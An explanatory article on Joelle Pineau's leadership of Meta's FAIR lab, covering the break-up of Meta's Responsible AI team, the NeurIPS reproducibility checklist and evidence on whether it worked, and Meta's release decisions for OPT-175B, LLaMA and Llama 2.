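# Joelle Pineau's leadership of FAIR and responsible research practices at Meta

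## Pineau, FAIR and the Responsible AI team inside Meta

Joelle Pineau is a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal who also worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from 2017 to May 2025. In her later years there, she led FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), the laboratory the company, then called Facebook, set up in 2013 to do long-range AI research and publish the results. She also introduced a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has required authors to complete since 2019.

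Pineau believes that research done in the open is more rigorous and more responsible. In *Building Connections Through Open Research*, a 2024 podcast interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, she said that researchers set a higher bar for quality, safety and privacy when they know outsiders will scrutinise their algorithms, data and tests.

For several years Meta also had a dedicated Responsible AI team, which examined the company's own AI systems for harms such as bias. Meta split the team up in November 2023, while Pineau was running FAIR. She does not appear to have led it herself. According to Meta's announcements, the two groups sat side by side in one organisation until June 2022 and in separate parts of the company after that.

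### From the Montreal lab to the head of FAIR

Pineau specialises in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. She joined the company in May 2017, according to her farewell post, quoted in TipRanks' *Meta AI research head confirms exit*. That September, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and FAIR's founding director, announced in *Expanding Facebook AI Research to Montreal* (2017) that she would lead a new lab in the city. FAIR already had sites in Menlo Park, New York and Paris. Pineau kept her post at McGill.

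Pineau gave open science as one of her reasons for joining FAIR. In *A conversation with Dr. Joëlle Pineau*, Pineau (2017) said that some companies share a little of their research and some share none, whereas FAIR was "an extreme model". The freedom to publish papers and code also made it feasible for her to spend half her time in academia. She later told University Affairs, in *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*, that the split was closer to 80% industry and 20% university by her last few years at Meta.

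Press reports disagree about when Pineau took charge of all of FAIR. *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025), an Associated Press story in Fortune, says she had directed it since 2023. *Meta's AI research chief to exit, jolting US$65 billion investment drive*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, says early 2023. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*, gives her tenure as "the past two years" in the text but "since 2017" in a photo caption.

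Meta's own pages resolve most of this. In June 2022 Meta (2022) named Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun as FAIR's leadership. The company's profile page, Meta's *Joelle Pineau*, gives her title as "Co-Managing Director" above a text that calls her Vice President, AI Research. Bordes was the other co-managing director, for his last three years at Meta according to AI-Pulse's *Antoine Bordes*. He left for a defence company, Helsing (2023), which announced his arrival on 15 March 2023. So Pineau led the Montreal lab from 2017, then ran FAIR jointly with Bordes, and became its sole managing head in early 2023. The last step is an inference from Bordes's departure, but it fits the press dates. "Since 2017" is therefore correct only for the Montreal lab, not for FAIR as a whole.

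### What FAIR was for

FAIR's founding mission, as Goldman quotes it, was to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all". At about the same time, the company built a second AI team, Applied Machine Learning. According to Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, FAIR was to push the technology forward, while the applied team was to put it into Facebook's products. The applied team, under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, built a platform on which engineers with little AI experience could train and deploy a model within days. By mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using it, and they had trained over a million models for jobs such as ad targeting and content moderation. Teams tried each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if likes, comments and shares fell too far.

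FAIR's researchers faced no such test. Pineau said in Washington AI Network's *Ep. 16* (2024) that the lab hires people with a record of solving hard problems, gives them a lot of computing power and lets them choose what to work on. They look five to ten years ahead for problems that Meta "doesn't know that it needs yet". Her example was robotics. Meta does not make robots, but some models from FAIR's robotics team ended up in the company's smart glasses, because robots and glasses both have to interpret the physical world.

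Other teams at Meta turned FAIR's research into products. "We're not necessarily the team that brings those innovations into product," Pineau said in Computer Weekly's *Executive interview*. An applied research group would take a FAIR model, work out how to scale it or adapt it to other data, and bring it to the product teams. The interview put FAIR at 500 to 600 people, while Goldman, citing the Financial Times, gives about 1,000 for 2025.

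Meta had a business case for giving the research away. Pineau told MIT Sloan Management Review that Meta can still use the results it publishes, and that the strength of its products comes more from the number of people on them than from any secret in the AI. She also said that Meta often releases its research models, but not necessarily the models running in its products, since releasing those would expose them to attack. Outsiders can therefore scrutinize FAIR's work far more easily than the systems that rank posts and place advertisements for billions of people.

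### The Responsible AI team

The Responsible AI team worked on those product systems. The team grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that the political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. Hao reports that in the following months the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked Quiñonero Candela to start a group to study how the company's algorithms affected society. The group was called the Society and AI Lab, and in 2020 it merged with a team working on data privacy to form Responsible AI.

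According to a post by Facebook (2021), the team built Fairness Flow, a set of tools that help engineers detect some kinds of statistical bias in their models and in the labels that the models learn from. The team also worked on model cards, which are short standard documents describing a model, and had begun to design a way of assessing the impact of AI products before launch. Tools like Fairness Flow are useful because a model can perform well on average but badly for one group. Pineau told MIT Sloan Management Review that teams see 95% performance overall and declare a model ready without checking how it performs for different groups of people.

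Hao thought the team's remit was far too narrow. In her account, the team concentrated on bias while misinformation and hate speech spread, because work on bias helped the company head off regulation, while serious work on misinformation would have slowed its growth. Her claim about motive is based on interviews with current and former employees and others, many of them anonymous. Her claim about scope is easier to check against Facebook's post, in which the company assigns the team fairness, documentation and impact assessment, and leaves the enforcement of content policy to separate "Integrity" teams.

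Meta also had a Responsible Innovation team, which ran workshops to help product teams foresee harms. Despite the similar name, it was separate from the Responsible AI team and ended separately. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported its closure in September 2022.

### Three reorganisations, 2022 to 2024

In 2018, FAIR and the people who would form Responsible AI came under one executive, Jerome Pesenti. He took over the day-to-day running of FAIR, while LeCun kept control of its research direction, according to Quartz's *Yann LeCun is stepping down as Facebook's head of AI research*. LeCun and Quiñonero Candela both reported to Pesenti. In June 2021, Facebook still described the Responsible AI team as part of its AI organisation. The team and FAIR were thus in the same organisation, and neither managed the other.

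On 2 June 2022 Andrew Bosworth, Schroepfer's successor as chief technology officer, split up that organisation. He argued in Meta's announcement that a central AI group found it hard to integrate its work deeply enough into products, so ownership of AI systems should return to the product groups. The Responsible AI team joined Social Impact, a group that makes tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platform, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. FAIR moved to Reality Labs Research, part of the division that develops virtual and augmented reality, with its mission and charter unchanged. Pesenti left the company. Besides helping to lead FAIR, Pineau was to head a new cross-functional AI leadership team that would evaluate AI progress across Meta.

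The move went badly for both groups. Goldman reports that many FAIR researchers left after the transfer to Reality Labs. The Responsible AI team was still working in January 2023, when Meta (2023) published an update on its efforts against bias, including bias in ad delivery. But the team was shrinking: it had started with 30 people in 2020, reached nearly 40 and then fallen to about 25, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a partly machine-written summary of reporting by Business Insider. One insider described the team's new purpose as making sure that "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti called the turn towards compliance reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone liked it. According to the same Business Insider reporting, as relayed in International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, layoffs had left "a shell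 of a team" that had little control over its own work and had to negotiate at length before it could put an idea into practice.

Meta broke up what remained of the Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to GenAI, a generative AI product organisation formed that February, and the rest moved to AI infrastructure, which builds the systems for developing and running AI products. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict said that Meta continued to invest in safe and responsible AI and that the changes "will allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". The former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

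This reasoning has some merit. Bosworth had made a similar case for the 2022 reorganisation, and a fairness specialist who sits with the people building a chatbot may well catch more problems than one who has to negotiate for access. But the specialists became less independent, because most of them now belonged to the organisation whose products they were supposed to question, and they no longer had a team of their own to back them in a dispute.

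Two months later, in January 2024, Meta put FAIR and GenAI in a single group, a change that a former FAIR leader described to Goldman as a "blow". Meta still referred to FAIR and GenAI as two teams in April 2025, but former employees told Goldman that open-ended research steadily lost priority after the change.

### How Llama passed to GenAI

By then FAIR had lost its best-known project, Llama, Meta's family of large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Meta released the first Llama model to researchers in February 2023. All accounts credit FAIR with that model, but they differ on who developed Llama 2, which followed in July.

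Goldman writes that Pineau and FAIR developed both the first Llama and Llama 2, and that a team in the GenAI group under Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice-president, took over afterwards. But Pineau told Computer Weekly that the first Llama came out of the research lab, while the GenAI group develops Llama 2 and 3 because they "are product-focused". Her account of who was responsible for Llama 2 is probably more reliable, since she was running FAIR at the time and had no obvious reason to give away credit for a success. Goldman may be describing where the research began. Both agree that GenAI was responsible for the models from Llama 3 onwards.

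Goldman reports that more than half of the 14 researchers who wrote the original Llama paper quit Meta within six months of its publication, many of them because of a fight with another Meta research team over computing power. Two of those who left founded Mistral AI, a French competitor.

### What Pineau did and did not control

On this evidence, Pineau did not make the decision to end the Responsible AI team. For its last seventeen months, the team was outside FAIR in Meta's published structure, in a part of the company she did not run. The only possible link is the cross-company leadership group, whose brief to evaluate progress in AI might have covered the team's work. But Bosworth's announcement gave the group no power over the team's staff or budget.

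Pineau appears never to have commented publicly on the break-up. The nearest thing to a comment is Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), an essay she signed as Vice President, AI Research, which came out on 30 November 2023, less than two weeks after the news. It does not mention the Responsible AI team. She writes that FAIR's "dedication to responsibility, openness, and excellence" first drew her to the company, and she closes on the lab's "culture of responsibility". She also says that sharing papers, code and models helps FAIR set the highest standards and helps Meta build safer and more equitable AI.

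In that essay, responsibility is a habit of good researchers that publication reinforces. The Responsible AI team had worked differently, with employees inspecting systems that nobody outside Meta could see. An outside researcher can download a FAIR model and look for flaws, but cannot do the same with an unpublished model that decides who sees a job advertisement. FAIR's openness was therefore a poor replacement for the team's work, however well it worked inside the lab.

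By her own account, Pineau's influence reached beyond FAIR in this period. She told University Affairs that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approached her directly because he wanted to turn the business towards AI, and that she then spent her last 18 months at Meta on the executive team. Her job was to build a company-wide AI strategy, explain the opportunities and risks, and defend decisions such as "keeping our research open" while other large companies were closing their models. She felt that her colleagues listened to her.

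This is her own recollection from after she left. The 18 months, counted back from May 2025, began around late November 2023, just as the Responsible AI team was breaking up and some months after Llama had moved to GenAI. She was arguing for openness at the top of the company when her lab was no longer responsible for releasing the models that mattered most to its business.

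## The reproducibility checklist and what it changed

Pineau encountered irreproducible research through her students at McGill, who were trying to improve another lab's reinforcement learning model and could not get it to work. They had to read the papers and the code and contact the authors before they found that some "creative manipulations" were necessary to approach the published results, Pineau recalled in Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility* (2019). Her remedy was the checklist of what a paper should report.

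Reproducibility here means getting results similar to a paper's by using the same code and data. A reproducible result can still be wrong, because the code may contain a mistake, but outsiders can at least find the mistake.

### Ten runs of the same algorithm

The problem is especially bad in deep reinforcement learning, the branch of Pineau's field that trains neural networks. Chance plays a large part in the training because the network starts from random numbers and then tries actions partly at random. A number called the random seed determines all these random draws. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) measured how much changing the seed affects the results. Pineau was one of the paper's six authors.

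"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters", a paper Pineau co-wrote, reports ten training runs of TRPO, a widely used algorithm, on HalfCheetah, a standard test in which a simulated animal learns to run. The runs had identical settings except for the random seed. Averaging them in two groups of five produced learning curves that looked like those of two different algorithms, although the groups differed only by luck. A standard statistical test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference. A researcher who had labelled one group "new method" and the other "old method" could have published the gap as progress.

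There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a single striking split shows only that such a result is possible, which is all Henderson and colleagues claimed. But common research practices made this a real risk. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own. Some researchers also ran several trials and reported only the best.

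Besides seeds, the choice of implementation and test affected results. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings. The original code scored 1,939, a second version 834 and a third 205. Another algorithm, DDPG, outscored TRPO by 5,037 to 1,255 on HalfCheetah but lost by 1,632 to 2,965 on Hopper, a less stable simulation. An author could make either algorithm look better by reporting only one of the two tests.

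Few authors gave readers the means to spot such problems. *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Pineau and Sinha, 2019) surveyed 50 reinforcement learning papers from leading machine learning conferences in 2018. Of these, 90% listed every hyperparameter (a setting that researchers choose before training) for their own method, but only 60% did so for the methods they compared it with. About 55% linked to code, and 20% explained how the hyperparameters were chosen. Only 5%, or two or three papers, included a significance test.

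There was also reason to think that better reporting would help. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to replicate 255 machine learning papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help. Still, the gap suggests that many replications failed because the papers left out information, and a checklist can reduce such omissions.

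### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

Pineau was the first reproducibility chair of NeurIPS, according to *Joelle Pineau's webpage at McGill*. The conference's 2019 reproducibility programme consisted of a code policy, a reproducibility challenge and the checklist.

The programme chairs drafted the code policy and the NeurIPS board approved it. It covered papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. If a paper was accepted, NeurIPS expected its authors to release code by the deadline for the final version, but did not enforce this. Authors could submit a rewritten version of the code they had used. They could also submit code that would not run because it depended on private data, special hardware or commercial software, as long as they explained what was missing.

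For the challenge, volunteers picked accepted papers, tried to reproduce their main claims, and published their reports online. They could contact the authors. Many volunteers were students whose professors had assigned the challenge as a final course project.

Pineau presented the 17-item checklist at NeurIPS in late 2018, and the organisers tried it out on the final versions of that year's papers. In 2019 all authors had to fill it in when they submitted a paper, and again for the final version if the paper was accepted. They answered yes, no or not applicable to each item and could add a comment.

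| Part of the paper | What authors say they include | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | Clear description of the mathematical setting, algorithm or model | Readers rebuild a different method from the one tested |
| | Analysis of complexity (time, memory, sample size) | Hidden costs that make a method impractical |
| | Link to source code, with all dependencies | Gaps between the description and the program that ran |
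| Theoretical claims | Statement of the result | A claim too vague to check |
| | Explanation of assumptions | Use of a theorem where it does not hold |
| | Complete proof | Mistakes in skipped steps |
| Figures and tables | How the authors collected the data, and how much | Conclusions from too little or unsuitable data |
| | Link to the dataset or simulation | Reruns on different data |
| | Excluded data and pre-processing | Quiet removal of inconvenient cases |
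| | Division into training, validation and test data | Tests on examples the model has already seen |
| | Range of hyperparameters, method of choosing them, final values | A carefully tuned new method against a badly tuned rival |
| | Exact number of runs | Averages over a lucky few |
| | How the authors ran the experiments | Unstated tricks |
| | Definition of the measure or statistic | One name for two different measures |
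| | Clearly defined error bars | Chance differences that pass for progress |
| | Average and variation | A best run that passes for a typical one |
| | Computing infrastructure | Reruns that fail because the hardware differs |

The checklist was about disclosure and set no minimum standard, so authors who had used three seeds could truthfully report three. No item covered significance tests, the least common practice in the survey of 50 papers, although the items on error bars and variation were closely related.

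### What happened in the first year

Pineau and colleagues found that authors reported providing code for about 40% of papers at submission and 74.4% of accepted papers at the final version, up from under 50% at the final version the year before. Volunteers claimed 173 papers for the reproducibility challenge, about one in eight of the roughly 1,400 that NeurIPS had accepted. An earlier challenge had drawn 90. Of the volunteers' reports, 84 went through review.

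Reviewers were less enthusiastic about the checklist, and only 34% found the answers useful for judging a paper. They cared more about code. They reported 5,298 times that a submission came with code, looked at it 2,255 times and found it helpful 1,315 times. In another 3,881 cases they had no code and wished they did.

On the checklist, authors said they had clearly defined their measures in 87% of submissions but had included error bars in only 49%. They marked error bars "not applicable" in 36%, though only about 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. So in at least a quarter of all submissions, authors whose work was not mainly theoretical saw no need to show how much their results varied, which was the weakness Henderson and colleagues had exposed.

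None of this is evidence of better science. Authors filled in the checklist themselves, and hardly anyone verified their answers. Reviewers did note whether they had seen code at submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed the authors' answer for 71.5% of the submissions said to include it. Some reviewers may have missed the code, but the figure gives little reason to accept the checklist's other answers without verification.

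There was also no control group, since every author had to fill in the checklist. The closest comparison is ICML, another leading conference, which encouraged authors to submit code in 2019 but had no checklist until 2023. Its share of papers with code rose from 36% at submission to 67% at the final version, so most of the increase at NeurIPS might have happened without the checklist. The challenge also didn't produce a success rate to compare with later years, because its organisers thought most reports were too nuanced to reduce to a score.

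Pineau and colleagues write that they "do not have concluding evidence" that the programme improved the quality of submitted or published work. They found that papers with code got higher scores from reviewers, but they warn that the paper's topic or the reviewers' expectations might explain such links. NeurIPS could have tested the checklist properly by assigning it to a random half of authors. It had already run an experiment on its review process in 2014, when it gave 10% of submissions to two separate groups of reviewers to see how often they disagreed.

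### Private data, proprietary code and computing costs

The most common objections were about material that authors could not share. Some datasets, such as medical records, must stay private. Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors who use private datasets also report results on a public one. Outsiders can then check the method, but they still cannot check a finding about patients, which may have been the point of the paper.

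Companies worried about intellectual property. Pineau and colleagues reply that many industry authors submitted code anyway, and that papers from industry had a higher acceptance rate than papers from universities. In her post for Meta AI, Pineau also reassured companies: "No one is demanding that a company release all its proprietary code and data." She wrote that they could publish artificial data, or part of the code, which others could read but not run. This is a sensible compromise for getting companies to take part, though nobody can reproduce a result, in Pineau's sense of the word, with code that does not run.

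Another objection was that few people can afford to retrain a very large model, even with the code. Pineau and colleagues answer that other teams reproduced both the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months. This doesn't resolve the objection for most reviewers and academics, who lack the computing power those teams had.

Some critics also feared that shared code would spread its mistakes, and thought that writing a program from scratch based on the paper was a better test. Pineau and colleagues agree that new implementations are valuable, but their strongest reply is that having the original code makes a method much easier to check or rebuild. The three versions of TRPO show how much independent implementations can differ, and nobody could have found out why without the code.

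### The checklist today

NeurIPS still requires a checklist, but it now differs somewhat from Pineau's. It covers research ethics and social impact as well as reproducibility, according to the conference's handbook for authors (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors now have to justify each answer in a sentence or two, and the conference publishes the answers with the paper. It rejects papers without the checklist before review, according to the official template reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), an unrelated paper. The conference encourages authors to submit code but still does not require it.

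Other conferences followed. The general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI introduced checklists in 2021, and ICML did so in 2023. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main language processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version.

The reproducibility challenge has lasted too. It is an official track at NeurIPS 2026, though the organisers describe it as an experiment in their *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. Papers must first pass review at the journal *TMLR*, and the organisers welcome successful reproductions as much as failed ones.

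### Whether checklists work

The largest study so far, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), found little effect from checklists. It used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven things, including code, public data and a description of the hardware. The share of experimental papers with both code and public data rose from 11% to 64%, but the improvement began before any conference had a checklist. The study also compared how fast each of the seven practices spread at each conference before and after it introduced a checklist. Only 15 of the 35 trends sped up, no more than would be expected by chance (p = 0.84).

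The NeurIPS results are somewhat more favorable to Pineau. Five of the seven trends there sped up, compared with ten of 28 elsewhere, although five out of seven could easily be luck. The change in hardware reporting was too large to dismiss, however. The share of NeurIPS papers describing their hardware had been growing by 0.8 percentage points a year, and after 2019 it grew by 11.7 points a year. The checklist had an item on hardware, which an author can satisfy with one sentence. Sharing code takes more work, and the growth in code sharing hardly changed, from 5.0 points a year to 4.9. Comparing trends can miss a single jump in the year a rule takes effect, so the checklist may have increased code sharing more than these figures suggest. But the best-supported conclusion is that it got authors to report hardware details, which are easy to include and which they used to leave out.

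Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the decade. They did not rerun any experiments, but inferred the figures from how many papers shared code and data, using success rates from an earlier study of just 22 papers. According to *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), most research on checklists has the same gap because it measures the quality of reporting rather than whether anyone could reproduce the results.

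Checklist answers are often careless. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers from papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that uses the ACL Rolling Review checklist. Authors who answer "no" to a question have to explain why, and 44.9% of these explanations were poor or in bad faith, many of them very short or empty. In 6% of the checklists, the answers contradicted each other. Authors also have a reason to answer "yes" untruthfully, since an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, cited by Jinnath and Zhao, found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted.

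The checklist is even less likely to catch dishonest authors. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) says the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution" and points out that someone who invented their results can tick "yes" for every item.

AI agents may now make it practical to check execution as well. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a trial on 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X conference. For every table and figure based on an experiment, each paper's authors stated the command to reproduce it, the expected output and how close the match should be. An AI agent then ran the code where it could. Of 133 results, 48 passed and 85 did not. Most of the 85 required no action from the authors, since a check can fail for reasons such as private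 data or a very long running time. But human reviewers approved 20 complaints about ten papers, including missing code, crashes and mismatches between code and paper. The authors had to resolve these before publication, and all did, although in some cases nobody confirmed a full reproduction.

This system uses the checklist as the starting point for a test, which can reveal wrong answers. The agents' work also needs checking. Dong and colleagues describe a similar project at ICML 2026 whose organisers had to withdraw a claim that a paper was wrong, because their reproduction had compared running times in different units.

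### Meta's part, and the end of Papers with Code

The checklist was a conference rule, not a Meta policy. FAIR's researchers had to complete it when they submitted a paper to NeurIPS, like all other submitters, and Pineau worked on it as an officer of the conference while employed at Meta. The company promoted the checklist in Pineau's 2019 post and in Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*, but neither post mentions a requirement for Meta's own teams, and there is no public sign that Meta adopted one. FAIR sometimes disclosed more than the checklist covers, as with the logbook of its OPT-175B language model. The rule did not apply to products that Meta launched without a conference paper, so it had no bearing on the later dispute over Llama 4's benchmark scores.

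Meta's most direct contribution was Papers with Code, a free website that matched machine learning papers with their code and ranked methods by benchmark score. The site became part of Facebook AI in December 2019. A few months later, its team published a checklist for the code itself, which Facebook AI said was part of the official submission process at NeurIPS 2020.

Meta shut down Papers with Code in July 2025, two months after Pineau left. No public evidence connects the two events. The data is still available, according to Coursera. CodeSOTA, a would-be successor, explains in *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) that the old rankings are frozen and the web address now leads to a page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Reviving Papers with Code* (2026), a Hugging Face employee posting as nielz_r announced a new version that uses AI agents to read papers and build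 the rankings.

NeurIPS controlled the checklist and could keep it going whatever happened at Meta, but Papers with Code depended on Meta to maintain it. Researchers who relied on the site had no say when Meta stopped. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook still refers authors to the Papers with Code guide to releasing code.

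## Which models FAIR released, which it withheld, and why

Pineau told University Affairs that FAIR had shared more than 1,000 models, datasets and pieces of code, which people had downloaded more than 2.7 billion times. Deciding what was safe to share was harder for a handful of models, which Meta gave only to approved researchers, released on disputed terms or kept to itself.

### Pineau's argument for release

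Pineau expects the prospect of outside scrutiny to improve a model before its release. Openness "drives us not to release anything that isn't very safe", she said in The Verge's *Meta’s AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023).

Pineau told MIT Sloan Management Review that after a model is released, academics and start-ups find flaws and report them quickly. Others contribute ways to reduce safety risks, new test data or tricks that speed up training, and Meta can use all of this before the technology reaches a product. She said openness also helps FAIR recruit and keep researchers, since many come from a scientific tradition of building on each other's work and want to give something back.

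Some of these claims are easier to test than others. Nobody outside the lab can observe how carefully people work there, though a model's documentation offers a clue. The value of outside scrutiny depends on how many outsiders have the model. Openness alone was clearly not enough to keep researchers, since so many of the original Llama paper's authors soon left.

Meta keeps many production models closed. Pineau told The Verge that it also releases research to a smaller group "when we don't know what the harm could be". She told Computer Weekly that a model should be open when there are safeguards against undue risk. Her example was Chameleon, a FAIR model that handles both text and images. FAIR released it without image generation because the safety measures for that feature were not mature enough.

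Outsiders have to infer FAIR's exact rules from its decisions and from interviews like these. Meta did not mention a written FAIR release policy when it announced OPT-175B, Voicebox and Audiobox. For OPT-175B, it cited guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups.

The table compares the main decisions. A model's weights are its learned numbers, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

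| Model | What Meta shared | Who could get the weights | Main safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | Weights, code, paper, training logbook | Approved researchers | Manual screening, non-commercial licence | Meta's update in July 2022 mentioned no leak |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Weights, paper, model card | Approved researchers | Application form | Weights leaked within about a week |
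| Voicebox, June 2023 | Paper, audio samples | Nobody outside Meta | Withholding the model | No outside copies to misuse |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Weights, code | Almost anyone who accepted the licence | Licence and use policy | Meta has few means of enforcement |
| Audiobox, November 2023 | Paper, public demo | Hand-selected researchers | Screening, watermark | Watermark passed Meta's own tests |

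### OPT-175B

OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, comes closest to the kind of release Pineau describes. It is the same size as GPT-3, which OpenAI then offered only as a paid service. Pineau told MIT Technology Review, in an article that Martin reposted, that the team deliberately matched GPT-3 in accuracy and toxicity so that researchers would have a similar model to study. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) lists her as one of six advisers on responsible AI conduct.

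Besides the weights and code, Meta published more than 100 pages of the team's notes on the bugs, crashes and reboots of a three-month training run. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures and several mid-run changes to the training settings. Emily Bender, a linguist and frequent critic of language models, praised the transparency.

Zhang and colleagues also published results unfavorable to the model. On a test of stereotyping, where a lower score is better, OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2. OPT-175B did worse in seven of nine categories, including gender and race. The team published these results and gave outsiders the means to investigate them, which is some evidence for Pineau's claim about higher standards.

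Access was much narrower. By late July 2022, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. Staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to people with previous publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. These rules favoured established researchers over independent critics. Approved applicants also needed 16 Nvidia V100 chips to run the model.

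Meta did not restrict the smaller versions in this way. At launch, anyone could download the versions with up to 30 billion parameters, and The Decoder (2022) reported on 23 May that Meta had added one with 66 billion. Meta had trained them on the same data as the largest model, so they probably shared many of its faults. The restriction therefore protected only against whatever extra harm the largest model could do.

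### LLaMA and the leak

In November 2022, before it released LLaMA, Meta put up a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science. It took the demo down after three days, following an outcry over false and sometimes offensive answers. Pineau told VentureBeat a year later that Meta had "probably misjudged" people's expectations of a research project, and had not supplied a guide to responsible use. When people asked why they had to fill in a form to get LLaMA, LeCun blamed the reaction to Galactica.

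LLaMA's main safeguard was the form people filled out to request access. Meta released the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon received more than 100,000 requests for access, according to The New York Times (2023). About a week after the release, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, making the full model available to anyone.

Gated access can fail completely if a single recipient breaks the rules, because nobody can recall the copies. OPT-175B had the same weakness, but Meta approved its users more slowly. LLaMA was also more practical to copy because its largest version had 65 billion parameters and needed less hardware.

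Zuckerberg decided to release LLaMA. Nover's *Why Meta opened up* reports that he sided with LeCun, who wanted an open release, although Meta's lawyers warned that it could bring trouble with regulators. Nover's account does not mention Pineau, but she later told University Affairs that open access to this type of model was her "passion project".

The lawyers had been right to expect attention. In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that closed ones could entrench the largest companies. But they said Meta should have expected the leak and appeared not to have done any meaningful risk assessment. They also objected that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to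 be a son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused to.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because LLaMA was a raw model for researchers and ChatGPT was a finished product. But once the weights leaked, the public had the raw model. The senators' complaint about documentation is more damaging to Pineau's argument. They wrote that Meta had given few details of its safety testing, apart from measurements of bias, while OpenAI had published more about its closed models. If openness reliably raised standards of responsibility, Meta should have disclosed more than OpenAI.

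Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "open science" at a staff meeting, VentureBeat reported. The senators had asked, among other things, whether Meta had guidelines for deciding when to withhold a model. No written answer to their questions appears to be public.

The senators had little evidence of serious harm so far. Their examples included people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that its makers withdrew because it gave false and troubling answers. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that the release was not an unacceptable risk. He said that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the leading closed models, and that a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released a better open model. This is a fair argument about how much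 harm LLaMA added, but it does not defend the safeguard, which failed at its only purpose.

### The Llama 2 licence

With Llama 2, Meta stopped trying to select users. Its GenAI group built the model, and The Verge corrected an article that had credited the release to FAIR. So the licence is evidence of what Pineau was willing to defend, but not of a decision by her lab.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets users run, alter and redistribute the model for free, including commercially. It forbids using the model to improve a competing language model and requires users to follow a policy that bans activities such as fraud, disinformation and creating malware.

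A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before Llama 2's release has to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. A company that passed that number later does not have to ask, so the clause applies only to firms that were already that large in mid-2023. Fortune (2023) concluded that Meta was targeting these firms. The licence counts monthly users and does not mention a fee, although The Verge described the limit as 700 million daily users and mentioned a licence fee.

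These restrictions led to a dispute over the words "open source". The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition, requires that a licence not discriminate against any group of users or field of use. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it objected to both the limit on large companies and the use policy, and asked Meta to correct its claim. It argued that nobody can predict which uses will prove valuable, and that Meta's policy could block beneficial work on controlled substances or critical infrastructure.

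Pineau defended the licence to The Verge as a balance between sharing information and the possible costs to Meta's business. Noting that she is not a lawyer, she also argued that existing licences do not suit AI models, which contain large amounts of outside data and could expose users to more liability for copyright infringement. Stefano Maffulli, the Open Source Initiative's director, agreed that licences need rethinking.

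Pineau's point about liability may justify new terms for AI, but it does not explain why a company's size should matter or why users may not use Llama 2 to improve a rival model. Those terms protect Meta's business, as she more or less admitted. Her point also does not answer the Open Source Initiative, which objected to the name "open source" and did not dispute Meta's right to impose limits. "Open weights" is more accurate. The licence covers the weights and code but not the training data, so outsiders could study Llama 2 but could not reproduce it in the sense she used for scientific papers.

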